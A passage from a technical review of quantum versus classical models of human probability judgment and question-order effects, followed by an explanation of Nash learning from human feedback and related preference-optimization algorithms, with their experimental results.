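A later experiment fits more comfortably. Busemeyer and Wang describe a task in which people saw faces that varied in width and lip thickness, and learned through training how these features related to "good guys", "bad guys" and the right action. In one condition they sorted each face into a group before choosing whether to attack or withdraw, and in the other they only chose. For the faces most likely to be "bad guys", the results were as follows:

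| Judgment | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sorted as bad | 0.83 |
| Attack after sorting as bad | 0.63 |
| Attack after sorting as good | 0.41 |
| Attack overall, with sorting | 0.59 |
| Attack without sorting | 0.69 |

People who did not sort the faces attacked with probability 0.69, compared with 0.63 for people who had just called a face bad and 0.41 for those who had just called it good. No mixture of 0.63 and 0.41 can give 0.69, so the first group cannot have been silently sorting faces in the same proportions and then attacking at the same rates. In the quantum account, they act while the category is still undecided, and an interference term of 0.10 accounts for the gap between their attack rate and the rate predicted from the people who sorted. An interface that asks annotators to classify a response before judging it could have a similar effect, but this experiment used faces and offers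 no evidence about how large that effect might be.

### When order should not matter

The model produces order effects, the conjunction fallacy and interference only when the questions are incompatible. Two questions are incompatible if no single set of axes represents the answers to both, so a person has to turn from one set to another. In the proof's notation, P_A P_B then differs from P_B P_A. If the two products are equal, the questions are compatible, so the model predicts no order effect and the ordinary rules of probability apply.

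*Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2015) explains that for the Clinton and Gore questions to be compatible, a person would need a space with at least four dimensions, one for each combination of answers: both honest, only Clinton, only Gore, and neither. The person could then be certain about both men at once, and the order of the questions wouldn't change the probability of any combination. But the number of combinations doubles with every new yes-or-no question, so twenty questions make more than a million. If the questions are incompatible, people can reuse a smaller space, but they lose some consistency.

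This suggests that order should matter less for familiar combinations of questions, which people have had time to think about together. Wang and Busemeyer cite two field experiments from the American presidential elections of 1988 and 1992, in which order effects on opinions shrank as election day approached. This fits, though many other theories would also predict that firmer opinions are harder to shift.

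Without such evidence, nobody can reliably tell in advance which questions are incompatible, and Wang and Busemeyer accept that this is still speculation. A researcher can therefore wait to see whether there is an order effect and then call the questions incompatible or compatible to match. Some questions also produce the conjunction fallacy even though they seem compatible. People commit it when they judge how likely a Scandinavian is to have blond hair, or both blond hair and blue eyes, although anyone can check both traits at a glance. Pothos and Busemeyer suggest that people mistakenly treat these questions as incompatible, perhaps because that takes less effort.

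The model makes a riskier prediction about repeated questions. Someone who says "yes" to Clinton and is immediately asked again should certainly say "yes" again, because their arrow already points that way. Answering the Gore question in between turns the arrow away, and in the toy example the probability of a second "yes" to Clinton falls to 0.50.

Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested the general prediction with 325 people and 12 sets of issues that had previously shown order effects. Pothos and Busemeyer report that the results supported the prediction, but point out that people may remember their first answer. *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory* treats repeating the original answer as the typical behaviour, even after another question. The basic model can't represent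 that kind of memory, because once the arrow has turned, its earlier direction can't be recovered from its new one.

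## Does the evidence single out quantum models?

The best evidence for quantum models of judgment comes from tests of the QQ equality, the prediction that people give different answers to two yes-or-no questions equally often whichever question comes first. In the 66 Pew surveys that Wang, Solloway and colleagues analysed in 2014, question order had a significant overall effect on the answers (p = 0.0004), but departures from the equality were consistent with chance (p = 0.46). However, this result is weaker evidence for quantum models if non-quantum theories also predict the equality.

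### Repeating the last answer

In Kang's classical alternative, people have a fixed tendency to say "yes" to each question, but sometimes just repeat their first answer when they reach the second. Let r be the chance of repeating, and let p_A and p_B be the "yes" rates when each question comes first. The answers can disagree only if the person does not repeat, so

P(answers disagree) = (1 − r) × [p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A)]

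Swapping A and B leaves this formula unchanged, so the QQ equality holds exactly. For example, suppose people repeat their first answer 30 percent of the time, and the "yes" rates are 70 percent for A and 40 percent for B. When B comes second, its "yes" rate is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49.

| | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to A | 70% | 61% |
| Yes to B | 49% | 40% |
| Answers disagree | 37.8% | 37.8% |

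Both ratings move by nine points, the equality holds, and nobody's beliefs are in superposition.

This model also predicts that the rating given second will always move towards the other one, and move further when the gap between them is larger, because the change in B's rating is r(p_A − p_B). This prediction turned out to be wrong. According to Kang, the supplement to the 2014 study found almost no relationship between the size of the gap and the size of the shift (a correlation of .04). In some polls, the two ratings also move apart or in the same direction, which simple repetition cannot produce.

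That result rules out one classical model, but others can also satisfy the equality. Suppose some people sometimes give the second question the opposite answer to the first, to seem balanced. If they do this with a fixed probability, their two answers also disagree equally often in both orders. When both ratings start below 50 percent, this habit raises whichever comes second. Kang proves that a mixture of groups satisfies the equality if each group does, provided that the mixture is the same in both orders. A population in which some people tend to repeat their first answer and others tend to reverse it would therefore satisfy the equality without the shifts being proportional to the gaps.

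Classical models need a coincidence or an extra assumption to get this result. If people in the example repeated a "yes" 40 percent of the time and a "no" 20 percent of the time, their answers would disagree 34.8 percent of the time with A first and 40.8 percent with B first. A projective model, which represents every answer as a projection, does not need these rates to balance. That makes it simpler, which is a real advantage, but it does not rule out the alternatives.

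### Priming as a cause of order effects

Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, trace the equality to memory. In their account, people answer a question by recalling relevant cases, and cases they have just used come to mind more easily. If "yes" to A usually goes with "yes" to B, then answering A brings back cases that favour the same answer to B. This makes differing answers less common by the same amount whichever question comes first, so the equality holds.

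Their account also predicts the direction of an order effect, which the quantum model cannot do without first estimating a parameter from the same poll. A question's rating should rise when it is asked second if a "yes" to it usually goes with a "yes" to the other question, and fall if the two answers usually differ. The correlation between a measure of this association and the actual order effect was 0.41 across the 72 data sets from 2014, and 0.71 among the 17 surveys with the largest order effects.

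These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the measure of association is part of the order effect. When B comes first, the change in A's rating is exactly

P(B) × [P(A after yes to B) − P(A)] + P(not B) × [P(A after no to B) − P(A)]

where P(A) is A's rating in first place. The measure that Costello and Watts use is the first of these two terms, so some correlation could arise from arithmetic alone. The account also gets half of the Clinton–Gore poll wrong. People who trusted one man usually trusted the other, so both ratings should have risen in second place, but Gore's fell.

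Costello and Watts also point to 2018 work by Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder on a class of classical models in which people repeat their choices. These models predict the QQ equality too. The equality therefore cannot establish that people follow quantum rules, although none of the evidence here shows that one classical mechanism explains all the surveys.

### Stricter tests of the simplest quantum models

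The simplest quantum models, which represent each answer as a single line, fail on the Clinton–Gore poll. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci tested these models more widely in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2016), using a strict set of predictions they call the Grand Reciprocity equations.

In these models, a "yes" to B after a "yes" to A must be as likely as the reverse. Each "no" line is at right angles to its "yes" line, so the angle between the two "no" lines is the same as between the two "yes" lines. Four rates must therefore match, but in the poll they were far apart:

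| First answer | Second answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to Clinton | Yes to Gore | 92% |
| Yes to Gore | Yes to Clinton | 74% |
| No to Clinton | No to Gore | 62% |
| No to Gore | No to Clinton | 89% |

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the equations against a large collection of existing data, and the simplest models failed in the great majority of cases. These models therefore cannot be a general account of order effects, even though they satisfy the QQ equality.

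Quantum theorists can fairly reply that Wang and Busemeyer's full model, which has extra dimensions, does not have to obey the Grand Reciprocity equations. But models without this constraint are harder to test, and Boyer-Kassem and colleagues point out that published work often does not specify the number of dimensions. They call for similar tests of the larger models, so that adding dimensions does not simply protect the theory from results that contradict it.

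### When people remember what they said

Adding dimensions does not help a projective model account for people who stick to an earlier answer. Suppose someone says "yes" to Clinton, then "yes" to Gore, and is certain to say "yes" to Clinton when asked again. In a projective model, if this certainty holds for every possible state of mind, the order of the questions cannot matter.

The proof is short. Let P_A and P_B again be the projections onto "yes to A" and "yes to B". After a "yes" to A and a "yes" to B, the person's arrow S has become P_B P_A S, apart from its length. If a further "yes" to A is certain, projecting onto A again changes nothing. If this is true for every S, then

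P_A P_B P_A = P_B P_A

Reversing the order of the projections leaves the left side unchanged, so it must also leave the right side unchanged. Therefore P_B P_A = P_A P_B, which makes the questions compatible and rules out an order effect. For the same pair of questions, a projective model can allow order effects or guarantee repeated answers, but not both.

Ozawa and Khrennikov got around this with a more general tool from quantum theory, the quantum instrument. A projection fixes both the probability of an answer and the state that follows it, whereas an instrument lets the modeller specify the two separately. The model can therefore preserve a person's answer to one question after they answer another. Kang reports that their model combines order effects, repeated answers and the QQ equality.

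But the repair weakens the original argument for quantum models. Kang also notes that Lebedev and Khrennikov have shown that general quantum measurements can violate the equality, so it is a prediction of projective models, not of quantum models in general. A theorist who uses quantum instruments has to choose one that satisfies the equality, much as a classical theorist has to choose repetition rates that do.

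### Two classical explanations of non-additive judgment

The conjunction fallacy also has classical explanations. Two of the most developed assume people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining a small sample of cases and counting how many fit.

In Costello and Watts's "probability theory plus noise" model, people count correctly except that they misread each case with probability d. Someone whose memory implies a probability P will then give this estimate on average:

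(1 − 2d)P + d

The noise pulls estimates towards one half, because there are more chances to misread a rare event as having happened than the reverse. The model also assumes people make more errors when they judge a combination of events. Suppose a reader's sample of women like Linda implies a 5 percent chance that she is a bank teller and a 4 percent chance that she is a feminist bank teller. If d is 0.1 for the single event and 0.2 for the combination, the average estimates will be 14 percent for "bank teller" and 22 percent for "feminist bank teller".

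Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, reach the same result without any misreading. They start from the fact that small samples are unreliable. Someone who has seen one throw at a coconut, and seen it hit, should not conclude that every throw will hit. A sensible person would combine the sample with a prior expectation about how likely events are in general. If k cases out of N fit, the estimate is

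(k + β) / (N + 2β)

where β sets the strength of the prior. With β = 1, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of two thirds instead of certainty. The model produces the conjunction fallacy if people use smaller samples for combinations, which are harder to imagine. With β = 1, a sample of eight for "bank teller" and three for "feminist bank teller" gives average estimates of 14 and 22 percent again.

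The match is exact whenever d = β / (N + 2β), so average judgments of single events, "and" statements and "or" statements cannot distinguish the two models. The models differ in their predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain given that it is cloudy. In two experiments on conditional probabilities, Zhu and colleagues found that their model described average judgments better. The same bias is a defect of memory in one model and a reasonable correction for limited evidence in the other.

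### Which probability rules do people break?

Both classical models are easier to test when people judge several related probabilities, because biases should cancel in some combinations of these judgments and not in others. Costello and Watts use such combinations to compare their model with the 2011 quantum model of the conjunction fallacy. Under probability theory, each expression in the table equals zero.

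| Combination of judgments | Noise model | 2011 quantum model, A considered first | People, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | Not zero | Close to zero |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | d | 0 | Positive |
| P(A and B) + P(B and not A) − P(B) | d | Not zero | Positive, by a similar amount |

In the noise model, each judgment includes the same extra amount, d. The first expression adds two judgments and subtracts two, so the d's cancel. The other two expressions add two judgments and subtract only one, which leaves d. For simplicity, these predictions ignore the slightly higher error rate for combinations.

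The quantum model predicts a different pattern. If people consider A first, the probabilities of "A, then B" and "A, then not B" must add up to the probability of A, so the second expression is exactly zero. If they consider B first, the third expression is zero instead. In either case, interference appears in the first expression and in whichever of the other two is not zero. But in people's actual judgments, the first expression was close to zero and the other two differed from zero by similar amounts.

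This is a serious problem for the 2011 model as an account of probability estimates, but less so for the quantum account of survey answers, which does not need to assume that the same formula covers probability estimates.

The noise model cannot produce the fallacy on average for events more likely than not, because extra noise then lowers the estimate for a combination. Yet Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, cite evidence that people commit the fallacy for such events too. They also object that the model pulls every estimate towards one half, even for impossible events, such as a flying cat made of cheese.

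### The Quantum Sequential Sampler

Huang and colleagues responded with the Quantum Sequential Sampler, a two-stage model that combines a quantum model with a process for producing noisy answers.

In the first stage, a person forms an internal probability. The model calculates it by adding an interference term to ordinary probabilities, which raises the internal probability of some "and" statements and lowers that of some "or" statements. If the term is zero, ordinary probability theory applies. The model assumes that people consider the likelier event first, so interference can make "A and B" seem more likely than the less likely event, but never more likely than the likelier one.

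In the second stage, the person turns this internal probability into a rating from 0 to 100. The rating starts somewhere in a range centred on 50 and moves up or down at random, with a pull that depends on the internal probability. Another parameter, b, can raise all ratings. In a simplified version of the model, the average ratings for an event and its opposite, written as fractions, add up to about 1 + 2b instead of 1.

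The researchers tested the model just before the 2020 American presidential election. They recruited 1,451 people online and kept the 1,162 who gave complete data and passed both an attention check and a screen for bots. Each person made 78 judgments about Donald Trump or Joe Biden winning particular states, such as the chance that Biden would win both Ohio and Michigan.

People often broke the rules of probability. They rated 59.4 percent of the "and" statements as more likely than at least one of their parts. In 36.7 percent of all cases, they rated the statement as more likely than both parts, which is a double conjunction fallacy. Their estimates of Biden's and Trump's chances of winning the same state typically added up to about 120 percent, when they should have added up to about 100 percent.

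The high fallacy rates are hard to interpret because much of the pattern could come from noise. If someone gave three different ratings in random order, the "and" statement would get the highest rating a third of the time and the middle rating another third. Random ratings would therefore produce double fallacies in 33 percent of cases and at least one fallacy in 67 percent, which is not far from what Huang and colleagues found. People were not answering entirely at random, though, since their ratings depended on the question, and those who did better on a short reasoning test committed fewer fallacies.

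### How much does the quantum part explain?

Huang and colleagues compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for extra parameters to a measure of poor fit, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Parameters | Average BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings chosen at random | 0 | 718.4 |
| Bayesian Sampler | 9 | 662.9 |
| Sequential Sampler without interference | 9 | 618.3 |
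| Quantum Sequential Sampler | 10 | 616.5 |

The Quantum Sequential Sampler beat the Bayesian Sampler by 46.4 points, but 44.6 of those points remain without interference. About 96 percent of the improvement therefore came from the classical parts of the model, such as the way it turns probabilities into ratings. For example, the upward push from b, which has nothing to do with quantum theory, is enough to produce the 120 percent totals.

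People differ in ways the average doesn't show. Adding interference significantly improved the fit for 576 of the 1,162 participants, when chance would produce about 58. With a much stricter threshold (p < .00008), the improvement was still significant for 95. This suggests the interference term captures something real in some people's judgments.

Huang and colleagues also fitted each model to the data with one kind of judgment left out, then used the model to predict those judgments. Lower scores in the table again mean better predictions.

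| Missing judgments | Bayesian Sampler | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" statements | 231.2 | 185.8 | 183.8 |
| "Or" statements | 204.7 | 217.0 | 209.6 |

Interference helped in both tests, so it does more than fit noise. But the Bayesian Sampler did best on the "or" statements. It was also slightly ahead on an older set of weather judgments, with a BIC of 1,607 against the Quantum Sequential Sampler's 1,610. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may treat familiar weather questions as compatible, and that repeated questions and rounded answers made the older data less suitable for the comparison.

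The model fits double conjunction fallacies worst. Interference can produce only single ones, so in the model double ones can only come from random variation in the ratings. But 62 percent of the conjunction fallacies in the experiment were double, so interference, which was supposed to explain the fallacy, accounts for at most a minority of the errors.

The comparison also left out an important rival, a sequential model with a classical mechanism for making "and" statements seem more likely on average. Without interference, the sequential model cannot produce this effect. A fairer test would add such a mechanism, such as noisier judgments of combinations, and check whether quantum interference still improved the fit. Until someone runs that test, the results support a model with an adjustable term for combined events more clearly than they support quantum probability.

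### Direct influence and residual contextuality

Researchers have also investigated whether any classical explanation of context could account for people's answers. In physics, some measurement results cannot be explained by giving each property a single value that stays the same whatever else is measured. Physicists call this contextuality. Testing for it in people is difficult because one question can directly affect the answer to another, an influence that physicists can largely prevent in their experiments.

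A method called contextuality-by-default separates these two kinds of dependence. A direct influence is a change in how often people give each answer. For example, a question about dentists might make fewer people say they like chocolate. Residual contextuality is any further dependence on context that these changes in frequency cannot explain.

*True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with three yes-or-no questions that people answer two at a time. Suppose half of the people say "yes" to each question, whichever question it is paired with, so there is no direct influence. Suppose also that nobody gives the same answer to both questions in a pair. If each person had one fixed answer to each of the three questions, at least two of those answers would match, because there are only two possible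 answers. Some answers must therefore depend on the pairing, even though the share of people who say "yes" to each question does not change.

For two questions asked in both orders, the test is simple. There is residual contextuality only if

|change in the rate of disagreement| > |change in A's rating| + |change in B's rating|

In the Clinton–Gore poll, the rate of disagreement changed by less than half a percentage point, while the two ratings changed by a total of about 15 points, so direct influence is enough to explain the answers. The same is true of any survey that satisfies the QQ equality, because the rate of disagreement then doesn't change at all. The QQ equality, which quantum theorists count as their best evidence, therefore rules out residual contextuality in these surveys.

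Basieva and colleagues report that reanalyses of many earlier experiments, including Wang and Busemeyer's question-order data, found only direct influences. Cervantes and Dzhafarov reported the first clear case of residual contextuality in human behaviour in their "Snow Queen" experiment, published in 2018. Basieva and colleagues then found it in further online experiments on simple decisions, which built on the same design.

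These results show that an account based only on direct influences is sometimes incomplete, but not that people follow quantum rules, since contextuality-by-default uses only classical probability theory. Basieva and colleagues stress that ordinary psychological models can produce both kinds of result, and mention a simple one that always produces contextuality.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to apply these tests to language models, which could help developers learn how AI judges respond to context. So far the results show more about how hard this is to measure than about how the models respond. In Kang's test of Qwen3-4B, the model was nearly certain of its answers for 17 of the 18 pairs of questions. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent barely helped, since it was nearly certain for seven of the eight pairs in that test.

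The QQ equality is uninformative when answers are this close to certain. For one pair, the model always said "no" to both questions in one order, but said "yes" to both 39 percent of the time in the other. Its two answers always matched, so the pair satisfied the equality despite a large order effect. Five of the 18 pairs satisfied the equality and 13 violated it, but some of these results depended on how the answers were labeled. Kang used the letters A and B to stand for the answers in 13 of the 18 pairs, and swapping the letters changed the result for four of those. None of the pairs showed clear residual contextuality.

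In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave the election task from Huang and colleagues to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, using profiles that matched the human participants. GPT-5 committed some conjunction and disjunction fallacies, but only single ones. Unlike people's probabilities, its probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100 percent.

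Imannezhad and colleagues note that the early quantum models, which allow single fallacies but not double ones, fit this pattern better than the newer models with added noise. But a much simpler rule would produce it too. If GPT-5 judged "A and B" by averaging its probabilities for A and B, the result would always lie between the two, so every fallacy would be single. The same rule for "A or B" would produce only single disjunction fallacies, and averaging in either case would not affect how the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up.

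## How does Nash learning from human feedback work?

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) changes what an AI system learns from human judgments. It does not try to explain how people reach those judgments, as quantum and classical models do. Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which first appeared in December 2023. They replace the reward model with a general preference model, which compares two responses directly. They then look for a language model whose responses no other model beats in more than half of comparisons.

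### Comparing responses without scores

A general preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Munos and colleagues built one by prompting a language model with a text and two summaries, asking which summary was better, and training its output to match people's choices. Because the model doesn't score each response separately, it can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, even one that no random utility model can produce, such as a cycle of three options in which each beats the next 90 percent of the time.

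Munos and colleagues assume that swapping the two responses flips the preference model's prediction, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. A network that reads two summaries one after the other is not guaranteed to behave this way.

### Why some policy always wins at least half the time

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. The win rate of policy π against policy π′ is the probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′, averaged over prompts. NLHF looks for the policy

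π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′)

The inner part of the formula finds the opponent that does best against a given policy π. The outer part picks the policy with the highest win rate against its own strongest opponent.

To see how high that win rate can be, imagine two players who each choose a policy and receive its win rate against the other's policy as their payoff. The two payoffs always add up to 1. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, there is a value v such that the first player can guarantee at least v, and the second can keep the first from getting more than v, which guarantees the second at least 1 − v. Both players choose from the same policies under the same rules, so they can guarantee the same amount. Therefore v = 1 − v, which gives v = 1/2. No policy can guarantee more than 1/2, because it wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself.

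The theorem requires policies that can mix responses at random, because in a cycle, a policy that always gives the same response loses to some other response, just as always playing rock loses to paper. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes the win rate as πᵀPπ′, where P is the table of preference probabilities, π is the policy's weights on the rows, and π′ is its opponent's weights on the columns.

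Maximizing win rate and maximizing average reward can lead to different choices, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that score 0, 0.69 and 2.20. One policy always gives the middle response, while another gives the worst response two thirds of the time and the best one third of the time. The mixed policy has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, but people prefer the middle response to the mixed policy's output 50.5 percent of the time. A win rate depends on how often a response wins, not by how much, so a few excellent responses cannot make up for many poor ones. Without restrictions on the policy, both objectives would pick the best response every time, but the difference matters in practice because training usually includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

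### A population with three types of people

Munos and colleagues use an example with three types of people to argue for mixing responses. Each type has a preference about one pair of responses and chooses at random within every other pair.

| Type | Share of people | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | A over B |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | B over C |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | C over A |

When ε is zero, A beats B two thirds of the time, because a third of people prefer A and half of the rest pick it by chance. Likewise, B beats C and C beats A two thirds of the time, so the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. These types are slightly odd, since a type 1 person prefers A to B but is indifferent between C and either of them. The mixture of three strict rankings described earlier produces the same cycle and the same Nash policy.

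When ε is not zero, the Nash policy picks A and B with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each, and C with probability 1/3 − ε. A policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward picks a single response, and a tiny change in the population can change which response it picks.

| Share of type 1 | Reward maximizer | Nash policy: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | Always A | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| 33⅓% | All scores equal | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% |
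| 32% | Always B | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| 30% | Always B | 35% | 35% | 30% |

In the last row, 65 percent of choices favour A over B, so a model that always gives A would beat one that always gives B 65 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy better reflects the diversity of the population and is less sensitive to small changes in the population.

The jump from A to B happens only without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives each response a third of the time and the penalty has a weight of 0.05. With type 1 at 30 percent, the reward maximizer would give B 56 percent of the time, C 29 percent and A 15 percent, and these figures would change smoothly with the population. Always answering A would still beat this policy, but only 53 percent of the time.

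The Nash policy also does not represent each group in proportion to its size. When the people who favour A become rarer, the policy gives C less often, but it does not give A less often. This is because a policy that always answers A must win exactly half the time against the Nash policy, so what A gains when the Nash policy gives B must equal what A loses when it gives C. As A's lead over B shrinks, the Nash policy can give B more often and must give C less often to keep the two equal.

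### Finding the policy with Nash-MD

Finding a Nash policy is harder than maximizing a reward because the best response depends on what the opponent does, and the opponent is improving too. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the training algorithm needs conservative updates to converge. Nash-MD, the algorithm Munos and colleagues designed to find a Nash policy, relies on a reference policy μ, normally the language model before preference training.

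The reference policy first appears in a penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one policy is from another, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give to the first policy's responses. Each player pays τ times its divergence from μ, so the game becomes

P_τ(π beats π′) = P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

This version has exactly one Nash policy, which gives an algorithm a clear target. The penalty also keeps the policy near responses on which the preference model is likely to be accurate. But a policy further from μ may beat the Nash policy more than half the time if we ignore the penalty.

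Each round of Nash-MD has three steps, where η is the learning rate:

1. Create an opponent by mixing the current policy π_t with the reference policy. The opponent gives response y a probability proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Calculate each response's win rate w(y) against this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each response by e^(ηw(y)), then rescale the results to add up to 1. This is the new policy.

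The first step mixes the two policies geometrically, by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. Suppose the current policy gives A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each, the reference policy gives each a third of the time, and ητ is 1/3. The current odds of 8:1:1 become 4:1:1, so the opponent gives A 67 percent of the time and B and C 17 percent each. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, A wins 50 percent of the time against this opponent, B 42 percent and C 58 percent. With η = 2, the new policy gives A 66 percent of the time, B 14 percent and C 20 percent. C gains the most because it beats A, the opponent's most common response. Further rounds bring all three towards a third.

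Many older algorithms for such games only converge on average. A policy that mostly gives A makes C attractive, a policy that mostly gives C makes B attractive, and so on, so the policy can keep circling the solution without reaching it. The average of all the policies along the way does approach the solution, but using that average would mean storing every past version of the language model and picking one at random for each response. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD's latest policy approaches the solution by itself, a property called last-iterate convergence. After T rounds with a suitable, shrinking learning rate, its KL divergence from the solution is at most

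8 / (τ²(T + 1))

This guarantee is weak when the penalty is small. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 in their experiment, which gives a bound of 12.5 after 10,000 rounds. A policy within that bound could still give a typical response from the Nash policy a probability about 270,000 times too low.

The proof also assumes that the algorithm can adjust every response's probability separately, which is impossible for a language model. The practical version generates one response from the current model and one from the mixture, compares them using the preference model, and adjusts the current model slightly to make winning responses more likely. It builds the mixture one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which gives a different distribution from mixing whole responses. Munos and colleagues left studying the effect of that difference to later work.

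### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using language models that were small even by 2023 standards. They trained a preference model and a reward model of the same size on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model agreed with people on about 78 percent of test pairs, and the reward model on about 76 percent. They then trained several summarizers from the same starting model. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 comparisons between each pair of summarizers.

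| Training method | Weight on starting model in opponent | Wins against starting model | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play | 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD | 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD | 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD | 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD | 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD | 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Fixed opponent | 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

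The best Nash-MD model beat all 13 other models in the comparison. Later work tends to quote its 60 percent win rate against RLHF, but that figure comes from the best of six Nash-MD settings. Results for neighbouring settings also jump from 60 to 52 and back to 56 percent. Sampling error of about two points would not explain these jumps, so chance differences between training runs probably matter. Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that NLHF is better than RLHF, and that a fair comparison would have to consider the quality of the two learned models. The preference model's small lead in accuracy might explain part of the result.

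The experiment is more informative about the choice of opponent. Training against the fixed starting model worked worst. Munos and colleagues suggest that the trained model learned to exploit flaws in the preference model. But it did worse even at beating the starting model, which it was trained to do. It won 93 percent of the time, compared with 98 or 99 percent for self-play and the best Nash-MD models. A simpler explanation is that a weak opponent soon stops providing useful comparisons, because almost every response beats it.

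### Self-play and Direct Nash Optimization

Later methods mostly tried to make training simpler or to prove faster convergence. SPO, which Swamy and colleagues published in 2024, drops the reference policy and has the current policy play itself. A response's reward is its win rate against the current policy, and training raises the probability of responses with high rewards. The reward changes every round, so a response that wins in one round may lose in the next. SPO guarantees convergence only for the average of its policies across rounds.

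Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, turned this update into a more ordinary learning problem. If response y wins 60 percent of the time against the current policy and y′ wins 40 percent, the ideal update increases the log-odds of y against y′ by (0.6 − 0.4)/η, where a larger η now means a smaller step. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) trains the next model to match these increases on a large batch of pairs. Rosset and colleagues prove that each exact update produces a policy that beats the previous one at least half the time. This doesn't guarantee overall progress when preferences are cyclic, because policies could move from A to C to B and back to A, each beating the last.

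The practical version of DNO takes several responses per prompt from the current model and adds one from GPT-4, which also judges the responses. The method keeps only pairs with a clear winner and trains on them with the loss function from direct preference optimization (DPO). Over several rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 7 percent to 33 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model.

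In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt the practical version and tested it in 2024. GPT-4o supplied the example responses and ratings, and was also the opponent and judge in the final test. After three rounds, the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 to 45.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8 to 18.4 percent for Mistral 7B.

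These gains are large, but they are weak evidence for the value of seeking a Nash policy. As Tsai and colleagues point out, the practical procedure is a form of repeated DPO and lacks the theory's guarantees. GPT-4o scored each response against written criteria, and preferences based on such scores cannot form a cycle. Removing GPT-4o's example responses, removing pairs from earlier rounds, or keeping only pairs that GPT-4o's response had won each lowered performance by 6 to 10 points, which suggests that the choice of training pairs matters a great deal. Each result also comes from a single run, and Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on their own output. When they used openly available models instead of GPT-4o for the ratings, Llama kept 62 percent of its gain and Mistral 82 percent.

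### Looking ahead before each update

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) addresses the circling problem by calculating each update twice. EGPO first takes a trial step against the current policy, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step against the trial policy. If the current policy mostly gives A, the trial step shifts it towards C, and the real step accounts for that shift, which reduces overshooting.

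In theory, EGPO's distance from the solution of the penalized game shrinks by a constant factor with each update, while the upper bound on Nash-MD's distance after T updates is proportional to 1/T. With random errors in the estimated win rates, EGPO approaches the solution at the same speed but is only guaranteed to get within a limited distance of it. However, the proof requires a learning rate below 1/(2N), where N is the number of possible responses. A language model has so many possible responses that the guaranteed speed is close to zero.

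Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, later proved similarly fast convergence for another algorithm in the original game, which has no penalty. Their result requires a Nash policy that gives every possible response some of the time. Every response would then have to win exactly half the time against that policy, which is implausible when some responses are gibberish.

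Zhou and colleagues also tested EGPO by training small language models on safety-related prompts, treating a learned preference model as the ground truth. EGPO's two best versions beat the starting model about 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the two best versions of Nash-MD. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat Nash-MD 53 to 56 percent of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also report that the preference model was non-transitive. Another method, MPO, beat Nash-MD 51 to 54 percent of the time, but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the starting model (70 to 72 percent). MPO beat both Nash-MD and the starting model, so these results don't form a cycle. They violate only strong stochastic transitivity, and only very slightly.

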